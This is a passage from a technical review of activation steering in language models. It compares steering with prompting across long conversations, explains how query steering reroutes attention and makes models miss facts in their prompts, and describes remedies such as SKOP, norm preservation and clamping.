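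At the end of the conversations, the filtered vector succeeded in 72 of 90 replies (80%), compared with about 64 of 90 (71%) for the system prompt. Replies from the same conversation aren't independent, and the test covers only one model and five concepts.

### A direct test of the steered cache

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, compared the two ways of handling the history. They built vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the same questions with a role prompt and with its default prompt. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B through 30 turns, with 18 conversations per condition, and a judge rated how well each reply fitted the role from 0 to 3.

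In the standard condition, the model processes everything before the new reply without steering, and the program adds the vector only to the new reply's tokens. In the "kept history" condition, the program reuses the cache from the earlier steered replies.

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
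| Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Vector, kept history | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| Role prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

Keeping the steered cache made no detectable difference to the rate of decline in either model (p = 0.66 and 0.33). This is evidence against the cache being the main cause of the problem, although a test with 18 conversations could easily miss a modest effect. The ratings in the table also cover the role rather than fluency, which is what collapsed in the 20-turn test.

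Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also used mild steering strengths, set so that the average coherence of answers to calibration questions stayed above a fixed floor. In the 20-turn test, by contrast, CAA produced fluent text only 65% of the time even at the start. Edits in the cache might do little harm at low strength but a lot at high strength. A test measuring fluency with both kinds of history at several strengths would settle this.

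Average adherence to the role fell over the conversation in every condition. The model's earlier replies in character may have acted as demonstrations and strengthened the role, as examples do in the personality experiments, but any such effect was too small to offset the rest of the conversation.

### Why an instruction given once fades

As a conversation grows, an instruction in the prompt has to compete with more text for attention, although, unlike activation steering, it makes no edits that could build up. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 15-token instruction would receive 15% of it in a 100-token context and 0.5% after ten turns of 300 tokens each. Real heads are selective, so these percentages are only illustrative.

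*DIAL* (2026) includes a ten-turn test that separates the two kinds of fading well. DIAL is a small trained network that reads an instruction and computes a separate edit for each token at one layer. It is trained to match the output of logit steering at various guidance strengths g, so a user can set how strongly the model should follow the instruction. The test used Gemma 2 9B, and each conversation consisted of ten unrelated AxBench requests. In one group of conversations, only the first user message contained the concept prompt. In another, DIAL edited every token at g = 2, with no concept in the prompt. A third group used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights fine-tuned with the same training signal, which takes the concept from a line of text at the start of the first reply. The table shows the concept score, which ranges from 0 to 2.

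| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Extra weights, concept named in the first reply | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| DIAL at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

Without any steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the prompt and the extra weights had lost practically all their effect by then. The extra weights were active at every token, like DIAL, but their effect faded as the prompt's did because the only information about which concept to show was in text near the start of the conversation. DIAL instead receives the instruction directly at every step.

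The prompt's effect faded much faster in the DIAL test than in the test by Xenos and colleagues, where a system prompt still worked in 71% of replies after 20 turns. They prompted for the concept "throughout your responses", and their follow-up questions stayed on the same subject, so earlier mentions of the concept remained relevant. In the DIAL test, each turn was an unrelated request, and a model might reasonably apply an instruction in the first message to the first request only. A fair comparison between prompts and vectors therefore has to use a prompt that clearly applies to the whole conversation.

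DIAL's effect more than halved between the first and the tenth turn, even though it kept steering throughout. A fixed vector such as CAA can't fade like this, because the program adds the same amount each time. DIAL computes its edits from the current activations, and it was trained to do so only on single requests. A second version was trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns in front of half of the requests. Its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original scored 0.75 at turn 10. Training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06. With the same change in training, the extra weights still scored only 0.12 at turn 10 when the concept appeared only once.

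### A prompt and a vector together

Since a prompt's effect tends to fade and strong vectors tend to damage the text, combining a prompt with a weak vector looks attractive. In single answers, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that adding a weak vector to the role prompt raised the share of fully successful answers by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points but slightly lowered coherence (from 95.3 to 91.7 out of 100 on Qwen).

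In Qwen, the combination of vector and prompt started 0.25 points above the prompt alone, but it declined significantly faster (p = 0.006) and ended at the same level. In Llama, the two started equal and the combination ended 0.13 points ahead. The combination's share of successful answers in Llama was also 11.1 percentage points higher over the last five turns (p = 0.047), but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose that window after seeing the first Qwen results and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They treat this lead, and a similar one of 13.3 percentage points for the vector alone in Qwen, as only suggestive.

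The combination did better in another part of the DIAL test, where every user message repeated the concept prompt. At turn 10, the repeated prompt alone had a concept score of 1.27 and an overall score of 1.34. Adding DIAL raised these to 1.62 and 1.47. Most of the improvement came from the repetition, which raised the prompt's concept score from 0.20 to 1.27. Repeating the prompt makes every message longer but doesn't require access to the model's activations. DIAL at g = 2 is a much stronger intervention than the weak role vector, which had the lowest strength that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried, so the two results don't show whether a plain vector would add as much to a repeated prompt.

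## Why does steering make a model miss facts that are in its prompt?

The conversation tests measured whether replies were fluent and showed the intended concept or role. A steered model can do well on both and still overlook facts in its prompt. In one example, the prompt states that a pizza delivery costs $15, and the model has to work out the total with a tip of one fifth. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B answers $18. When steered towards power-seeking, it replies that it can't work out the total because the price is missing.

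The example comes from *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), which is by a different team from *SteerCheck*. *Don't Lose Focus* attributes such errors to attention rerouting, in which the vector changes which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to, so the few tokens that matter get less attention. Its analysis covers a less common form of steering, which adds the vector to a head's queries rather than to the residual stream.

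### How a model picks up a fact from its prompt

The model can't have learned a fact like Ashley's pizza price in training, so attention heads have to copy it from the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests this directly with prompts like "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, blocking attention from the answer to the name in layers 23 to 27 removed 59% of what the model gained from having the fact in the prompt. Blocking it in earlier layers removed none of it. The rest of the information reached the answer through other tokens that had already picked up the name. The test used only seven facts, so the 59% is uncertain (95% interval 41% to 81%).

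Only a few heads specialise in this kind of copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question about it, a test known as "needle in a haystack". As the model copied words from the hidden sentence, they counted how often each head attended most strongly to the word being copied. About 3–6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the words, and the researchers called these retrieval heads. Switching off the top 50 brought the test score below 50% in every model, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage.

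The models still wrote fluently without their retrieval heads, but they missed facts in the prompt. When the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, one model suggested going to the beach. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, switching these heads off hurt performance a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning and hardly at all when it gave only the answer. The model typically went wrong by overlooking information in the question, as with the missing pizza price.

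Newer models also have retrieval heads, including the Llama model in the pizza example. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained this model to prefer its normal answers to answers it had written with its retrieval heads switched off. Its average score on tasks with 128,000 tokens of context rose from 46.4 to 48.7. When the rejected answers were instead written with random heads switched off, the score rose to 47.0.

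### What steering a query changes

If the current token's query is q and an earlier token j has the key kⱼ, both with D entries, the attention score before softmax is

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √D.

Query steering, which Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, proposed, adds m·r to the query. The vector r is the difference between the head's mean queries on texts with and without the behaviour. The new score is

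(q + m·r) · kⱼ / √D = sⱼ + m (r · kⱼ) / √D.

Every token's score therefore changes by an amount that depends on its key. Adding the same number to all scores would leave the softmax weights as they were, so only differences between the changes matter. For two tokens i and j, the gap between their scores changes by

m · r · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √D,

and the ratio of their attention weights is multiplied by the exponential of this number. The same reasoning explains why Torop and colleagues don't steer keys. Adding a vector u to every key raises every score by q·u, and the weights stay the same.

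Suppose the query is (2, 1), the pizza price has the key (3, 1) and an unimportant word has the key (1, 2). Ignoring the division by √D, their scores are 7 and 4, so the price would get 95% of the attention if these were the only two tokens. Adding r = (−1, 1) changes the query to (1, 2), which makes both scores 5 and gives each token half of the attention. Adding r = (1, 2) instead raises both scores by 5, to 12 and 9, so the price keeps its 95%.

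Luo and colleagues first recorded which tokens each head in a real model normally attends to. They used 4,000 prompts covering mathematics problems, instructions, everyday physical reasoning and questions about stories. They defined a head's focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking at strength m = 4 reduced the share of attention on the focus tokens by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, where each case is one head at one generated token. In 10% of cases, the share fell by at least 25 points. These drops became more frequent as m increased.

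### Why long prompts make it worse

The harm from a given change in scores depends on how many other tokens compete for attention. Suppose that one important token scores 8 and n other tokens all score 0. The important token's share of the attention is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n).

The table shows this share before and after steering lowers the token's lead from 8 to 6.

| Lead of the important token | 100 other tokens | 1,000 other tokens | 10,000 other tokens |
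|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 75% | 23% |
| 6 | 80% | 29% | 4% |

After steering, the head still gives the important token most of its attention when there are 100 other tokens, but with 1,000 it mostly attends to the others. The log odds of the important token's share equal its lead minus log n, so steering lowers them by 2 at any prompt length. In the longer prompt they are already close to zero before steering, because each tenfold increase in length lowers them by 2.3, slightly more than steering does.

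The table also shows that attention spreads more thinly as the prompt gets longer, even without steering. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a similar rule from a mathematical model of attention. To stay focused on one token, the transformer has to multiply its attention scores by a factor that grows roughly with log n.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, saw the effect in a small model they had trained to name the right document in a collection. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some attention heads still found the right document more often than the model named it. Scaling the attention scores with log n and letting some layers attend to fewer documents raised the share of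 correct answers on one dataset from 0.2% to 20.0%. When a model is steered and its prompt is long, the fact it needs has both a smaller lead and more competitors.

A many-shot prompt should be less vulnerable to steering than a prompt with one crucial fact, because its demonstrations repeat the same information. If 100 answers in the demonstrations each had an attention score 8 points higher than each of 1,000 other tokens, together they would receive 99.7% of the attention. If steering lowered that lead to 6 points, they would still receive 97.6%. These figures are only a calculation, and Luo and colleagues did not test demonstrations. Many-shot prompts may lose this advantage when most of the examples are ambiguous, because the model then depends on a few clear ones, which could lose attention as easily as a single fact.

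### Removing all rerouting removes the steering

An obvious remedy is to strip from r everything that changes the attention weights. This requires r to have the same dot product with every key, or

r · (kⱼ − k̄) = 0 for every token j,

where k̄ is the average key. But a query influences the rest of the model only through the attention weights. A vector that meets this condition exactly leaves each head's output unchanged, so it doesn't steer at all.

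Luo and colleagues also tested an approximate version, which removes r's components along the directions in which a head's keys vary most. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks recovered, but removing directions that account for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The directions that produce the steering effect evidently overlap with those in which keys vary most.

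In query steering, rerouting attention causes both the intended effect and the damage. It would be useful to know whether removing some of the rerouting could reduce the damage and keep the intended effect.

### SKOP

Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the part of r that shifts attention between focus tokens and the remaining "tail" tokens. It has four steps:

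1. For each head, take pairs of one focus token a and one tail token b from the ordinary tasks, and compute the difference between their keys, Δ = kₐ − k_b.
2. Average the matrix ΔΔᵀ over many pairs. Call the result Σ. The expected squared change in the gap between focus and tail scores is then m² · rᵀΣr / D.
3. Find the directions that contribute most to Σ, enough of them to cover 90% of its total, and subtract r's components along them.
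4. Make this change only in the 20% of heads where the original vector disturbs the gap most for its length, as measured by rᵀΣr / (r·r). The other heads keep the original r.

In the pizza example, the price's key minus the unimportant word's key is Δ = (2, −1). The harmful vector r = (−1, 1) has the dot product −3 with Δ, and Δ·Δ = 5. Removing its component along Δ gives

(−1, 1) + (3/5)(2, −1) = (0.2, 0.4).

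The new vector raises both tokens' scores by 1, so the price keeps its lead of 3. A third token with the key (4, 3) would gain 2, so the vector can still draw attention to that token.

Luo and colleagues suggest that SKOP still steers mainly by redistributing attention among the focus tokens, but they haven't confirmed this. SKOP can't perfectly preserve the differences between focus-token and tail-token scores, because then the differences among the focus tokens would also stay fixed and attention wouldn't change at all. Its remaining effect must come from the directions it leaves in place and the 80% of heads it doesn't touch.

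A test on Gemma 2 9B fits this. Without SKOP, steering gave an average power-seeking score of 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.62 for the unsteered model. Covering 50% of Σ lowered the score to 2.49, 90% to 2.25, and 99% to 2.09. At the standard setting of 90%, SKOP kept about two thirds of the gain from steering. However, in the main comparison for the same model and behaviour, query steering without SKOP scored only 1.93, so it is unclear how much SKOP weakens steering there.

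### Which part of the vector does the damage?

To check that SKOP removes the right part, Luo and colleagues split r into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and added each part separately to only the 20% of heads most at risk in Llama-3.1-8B. The third column is the average accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The last column is the share of cases in which the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention.

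| Vector added to the high-risk heads | TruthfulQA score | Accuracy on other tasks | Large loss of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| All of r | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part achieves 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and causes 21% of its loss on the other tasks. The removed part hardly steers at its original scale, but it causes much of that loss. When scaled up, it steers almost as well as the kept part but does far more damage.

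SKOP also shortens the vector slightly, which alone might explain the improvement. A control experiment steered all heads but shortened r in the high-risk heads to its length under SKOP, without changing its direction. TruthfulQA scores were almost equal, at 64.5 for the shortened vector and 64.1 for SKOP, but accuracy on the other tasks was 36.4% with the shortened vector and 62.6% with SKOP. The vector's direction therefore matters in these heads. Leaving the high-risk heads unsteered gave lower scores than SKOP on both TruthfulQA (58.2) and the other tasks (56.6%).

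### Mathematics and other tasks

The main comparison covers two models, four behaviours and seven other steering methods. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracies averaged over the four behaviours. Besides GSM8K and HellaSwag, the tasks include IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ARC, a set of science questions.

| Method | Power-seeking (1–4) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | IFBench |
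|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 26.2 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| Steering the attention input | 2.91 | 81.6 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 6.0 |
| SADI | 2.58 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 25.0 |

SKOP steers about as strongly as plain query steering but lowers GSM8K accuracy by 8.6 points instead of 52.7. The pattern is similar for Gemma 2 9B, whose GSM8K accuracy is 79.0% without steering, 20.4% with plain query steering and 66.4% with SKOP.

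The very low accuracies of the other methods are partly due to the set-up. For each method and behaviour, Luo and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most steering, without regard to accuracy, and then used it on the other tasks. Someone who needs correct answers would choose a smaller m. Luo and colleagues also added the CAA vectors at every layer, whereas CAA usually uses one, so the 14.0% doesn't measure how ordinary CAA affects accuracy on mathematics.

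SKOP and SADI are more closely matched. SADI amplifies selected attention-head outputs by an amount that depends on the prompt. It scored 8 points lower than SKOP on GSM8K but 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, so the better choice depends on how much a user values performance on each benchmark.

The GSM8K test used only 100 questions, so its standard error is nearly 5 points. The difference between SKOP and plain query steering is far larger than that, but the difference between SKOP and the unsteered model is not. Also, 1,000 of the 4,000 examples used to find SKOP's directions came from GSM8K. When the examples were all questions about stories instead, SKOP's average accuracy over the four tasks was 42.7%, compared with 55.5% for the usual mixture. Plain query steering averaged 26.6%, and the unsteered model averaged 59.6%. SKOP therefore still protects accuracy when its examples are quite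 different from the tasks, but it works better when they are similar.

Luo and colleagues counted how often this kind of error occurred across the 100 questions, which include the pizza problem. At m = 5, plain steering towards power-seeking reduced accuracy from 75% to 53%. Eleven answers included a false claim that the prompt lacked necessary information. These errors can account for at most half of the lost accuracy. With SKOP, accuracy was 70% and only one answer included such a claim. SKOP's answers still scored 2.43 for power-seeking, compared with 2.50 for plain steering and 1.15 for the unsteered model.

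### Prompts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens

If steering takes attention away from important tokens, it should do the most harm in long prompts. To test this, Luo and colleagues used needle-in-a-haystack tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark, in which the model has to find a value hidden in irrelevant text. They steered Llama-3.1-8B during these tasks to put its whole answer in quotation marks, using a vector built from prompts with and without an instruction to do so. The table shows the percentage of answers that had the right format and the percentage that contained the right value.

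| | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format** | | | | | |
| Plain query steering | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| **Retrieval** | | | | | |
| No steering | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Plain query steering | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
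| SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

Plain query steering barely affects retrieval in prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, so a test with only short prompts would not have revealed the problem. At 16,000 tokens, the model fails to find the value in 27% of cases, compared with 2% without steering. SKOP reduces the failures to 12%, which is still more than five times the rate without steering.

The effect of steering also weakens as the prompt grows, and dilution may again be the reason. Query steering increases attention to tokens whose keys match r, but in a longer prompt attention is spread over more tokens. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

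This test covers one simple task on one model, and its formatting instruction is very different from the character traits in the other tests. The strongest commercial models accept prompts far longer than 16,000 tokens. An experiment that steered a model on prompts with a fact hidden among many demonstrations would be more relevant to few-shot prompts.

### Steering the residual stream

This explanation is harder to apply to most of the vectors in the earlier sections, because they act on the residual stream. Adding m·d to a token's activation there changes its query, its key, its value and the input to the feed-forward part of the layer. The changed query redirects attention as described above, but the model may also lose accuracy for other reasons. Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream steering to future work.

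Part of their algebra still applies. They prove that if the same vector is added to every token's input to an attention layer, the change in the keys cancels out in that layer's attention weights, so only the change in the queries affects them. This requires steering every token, but Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. In that case, the answer's tokens can gain or lose attention relative to the facts in the prompt, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

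Changes in attention are not always harmful. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studies prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Its steering directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many simpler components. Several directions with strong steering effects made most heads in a later layer attend more to the correct answer in the prompt, although some of them first lowered attention to it in the layer right after the steering.

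Residual-stream steering may also depend less than query steering on rerouting attention for its intended effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from refusing requests. At every step, they replaced all the attention weights in the steered run with those from an unsteered run. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average. Freezing the values that the attention heads copy reduced it by 64%. Freezing the attention weights would completely remove the effect of query steering.

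If this holds for other behaviours, steering the residual stream with the attention weights frozen could keep most of the effect. This would require running the model twice for every token, whereas SKOP adds almost no computation once its directions are known, and the prefix steering of Zhu and Zhu only limits how many tokens receive the vector. Cheng and colleagues measured refusals, not accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether freezing attention would also stop a model from missing facts. Repeating it on GSM8K with a CAA vector would show how much of CAA's accuracy loss there comes from rerouted attention.

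## How much fluency and task performance does stronger steering cost, and can the loss be reduced?

SKOP doesn't cover vectors added to the residual stream. The simplest way to limit the damage from these vectors is to lower m. How much that helps depends on how quickly the steered behaviour and the damage each grow with m.

### The curve as the strength rises

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, measured both the effect of steering and the quality of the output in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to steer the models to continue toxic prompts less toxically, and neutral prompts with fear or sadness. For each goal, they took the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between texts with and without the trait, added their directions and scaled the sum to length 1. Classifiers scored the output's toxicity or emotion. They measured quality by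 perplexity under an older model, GPT-2, and by the share of three- and four-token sequences that recur in a text.

In both models, the behaviour at first grew with the steering strength m while perplexity and repetition barely changed. Then the behaviour levelled off, and beyond that point perplexity and repetition rose sharply. Eshraghi and colleagues chose strengths just below this point, 2 to 2.5 for Llama and 30 to 35 for Gemma. The vectors have length 1 in both models, so the difference probably reflects the size of the models' activations. Swapping the settings would presumably ruin Llama's text and have almost no effect on Gemma.

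The strength beyond which steering makes outputs worse overall also varies between models, even on a common scale. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that stronger steering made the concept more present in all three models' outputs but reduced fluency and relevance to the instruction. With steering towards the opposite of a concept, the Qwen model's overall score peaked at a strength of 0.25 and fell at 0.5, where its text was most repetitive. The other two models were still improving at 0.5. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that perplexity barely changed at the best strengths, 0.4 to 0.6, and worsened markedly only from 0.8.

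*Steerable by Design* (2026) subtracts a concept's direction from the activations of models that already show the concept because of a prompt, a steering vector or extra trained weights. When the subtracted vector was twice as long as the activation, every model lost most of the concept and nearly all of its fluency. Weaker steering had limited effect on a concept produced by a prompt. When the text kept at least 80% of its original fluency, subtracting the difference-of-means direction removed 10–43% of the concept if a prompt, extra weights or a classifier-based vector had produced it, and 51–65% if a difference-of-means vector had.

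### Why a small push costs little

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the flat start of the curve with their simplified model. There, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(m·M(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. M(z) is the token's average log probability in texts about the target concept minus its average in the comparison texts. They measure the damage by how much the average surprise per token, the logarithm of perplexity, rises on ordinary text. For small m this is

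rise in surprise ≈ ½ · m² · (variance of M),

where the variance is taken over the tokens that could come next and averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to m, so the first small push costs almost nothing.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have M = 1 and M = −1, so the variance of M is 1. The exact rise in surprise is 0.03 at m = 0.25, 0.12 at m = 0.5, 0.43 at m = 1 and 1.33 at m = 2. Doubling a small m roughly quadruples the rise, and later doublings multiply it by a somewhat smaller factor. Real models showed the same U-shape around m = 0 on a million tokens of web text. The curve flattened at very large strengths because the output no longer depended on the prompt.

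If the examples in a few-shot prompt supplied half of the intended shift, the user could halve m and cut this part of the loss to about a quarter. But the formula describes average loss on ordinary text, and nobody has checked it on few-shot prompts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also suggest choosing m by first finding the largest strength at which the text hasn't degenerated, then searching below it for the strength that shows the concept most while keeping the rise in surprise within a fixed limit. The search is still necessary, but it covers a smaller range.

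### Accuracy losses of five points and of twenty

Published estimates of how much steering reduces task performance differ widely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, for several models, behaviours and steering strengths. The largest changes were typically below 5%.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written description of a behaviour into changes to sparse-autoencoder features and chooses the strengths automatically. The models answered 171 MMLU questions while adopting one of 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. A language model graded behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

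| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The format of the test probably explains part of the disagreement. Sprejer and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a model impaired by steering more room to go wrong, and they counted answers without a valid answer tag as wrong. Across individual answers, coherence and correctness correlated at about 0.3. Steering strength matters too. Auto Steer sets the strength automatically, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy weaker steering would have preserved.

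The loss also depended on how far the behaviour was from an ordinary exam answer. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be concise or diplomatic left accuracy at 60.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.2% with humorous steering and to 24.7% with educational steering. Adding the prompt recovered some accuracy in both models, though much less than removing the steering would have. The prompt strengthened the behaviour in the smaller model but weakened it in the larger one.

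Steering can degrade open-ended text just as badly. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the topic was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

### Five methods on base and instruction-tuned models

Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool on two instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues made a broader comparison of prompting, light fine-tuning and three steering methods. They used Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion), each in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

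In the first task, the models had to bring a concept such as "carrot" into their answers to 100 unrelated requests, like "Describe a place" or "Tell a story". There were 60 concepts, and every combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. The methods worked as follows:

- The prompts were single sentences that made the concept the model's speciality, such as "You are an expert of carrots".
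- Fine-tuning trained a small set of extra weights for 30 steps on 400 sentences about the concept.
- CAA added its difference of means to the attention output of every layer.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) also acted on attention outputs, but took its direction from a classifier and changed only the last token.
- Linear AcT rescaled and shifted each entry of the activations, so that their distribution came to resemble the one found on texts about the concept.

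Whenever steering introduced the concept in base models, fluency and relevance to the request dropped considerably. Much of the loss came from repetition. SmolLM3, steered towards carrots with Linear AcT, wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced the concept with fluency and relevance. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more fluent texts that were more clearly about the concept. Steering worked less well in larger models, whereas prompting worked better. Macocco and colleagues tentatively attribute this to larger models having stronger default tendencies.

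Instruction-tuned models hardly responded to steering. Their concept scores were barely above those of unsteered models, and most of their texts looked unsteered. When asked to "Imagine a world", such a model described a world competently but left out the concept. Its fluency stayed near the maximum only because the steering had changed so little.

This resistance may not conflict with the earlier results of Panickssery and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues, who all steered instruction-tuned models. They measured shifts between two fixed answers, and log odds can shift without making a model talk about carrots when asked for a myth. The resistance may also have appeared because the steering strength was too low. Macocco and colleagues recommend a separate search for the best settings for every combination of model and method, where the method allows it. In the 20-turn test by Xenos and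 colleagues, CAA brought concepts into many of Qwen3-8B's replies but greatly reduced their fluency. Steering may therefore overcome the resistance if one accepts enough damage to the output.

The second task was to reduce toxicity in the models' responses to prompts designed to provoke it. All three steering methods beat both prompting and fine-tuning, often by a significant margin, and even instruction-tuned models became at least mildly less toxic under steering. Macocco and colleagues' own ratings agreed closely with the judge's on this task (kappa 0.86), so the reversal from the first task is unlikely to come from the scoring.

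They don't explain the reversal. One plausible reason is that toxic text in the prompt weakens a request to be polite, while a steering vector acts regardless of what the prompt contains. Removing a trait may also harm fluency less than adding a topic, because the model doesn't have to fit an unrelated subject into its answer. They tested removal only on toxicity. Their ten prompts were also simple, so more carefully optimised ones might close the gap.

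### Activations outside their normal range

Researchers mostly blame two features of ordinary steering for the loss of quality. The first is that a strong push moves activations out of the region that the later layers can process, which is also how Xu and colleagues explain the bending curve.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured how far steering moves activations. They steered the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty and compassion. For honesty, their vector is as long as the gap between the average honest and average dishonest responses along the steering direction, so a strength of m = 1 moves an average dishonest response to the honest average. The best uniform setting for honesty in Llama was m = 4, which moves that response three gaps past the honest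 average. At the largest strengths in Qwen, projections onto the steering direction lay up to about 50 standard deviations from the honest average and up to about 100 from the compassionate one.

Measuring how far steering moves activations from their normal range doesn't show whether that distance causes the damage. A better test is to bring the activations back towards that range while keeping the steering effect. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this with a second model, trained to generate realistic activations. In Llama 8B, combining this model with a difference-of-means vector gave a better trade-off between sentiment and fluency than the vector alone, for both positive and negative sentiment.

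The second possible cause is that steering pushes every token equally, which Heyman and Vandeputte avoid by using token-specific strengths. The remedies below address one or both possible causes.

### Restoring the length and capping the projection

Norm preservation shortens the steered activation to its original length:

new activation = (v + m·d) · |v| / |v + m·d|.

With v = (1, 2), d = (3, 1) and m = 2, steering gives (7, 4), which is 3.6 times as long as v. Shortening it to the length of v, without changing its direction, gives (1.94, 1.11).

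Norm preservation helps by making later layers' outputs larger relative to the steered activation. Each part of a transformer layer rescales its input before using it, so the next layer would compute the same output from (7, 4) as from (1.94, 1.11). But an output of length 1 is 3.6 times as large relative to an activation of length 2.2 as it is to one of length 8.1. Later layers therefore have a better chance of correcting the steered activation. Norm preservation doesn't limit the change of direction, though, so at large m every token's activation still ends up pointing along d.

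Clamping limits the other quantity, the projection on the steering vector. If d has length 1 and s = v′·d is the projection of the steered activation v′, clamping replaces v′ with

v′ + (ŝ − s)·d,

where ŝ is s moved to the nearest end of an allowed range if it lies outside. Take d = (0.6, 0.8), v = (1, 2) and m = 10. The projection is 2.2 before steering and 12.2 after it, at (7, 10). With an upper limit of 8, clamping returns (4.48, 6.64). A token that started at a projection of 5 would also end at 8, so a token that already shows the behaviour gets a smaller push. Once the limit applies to every token, raising m further has no effect.

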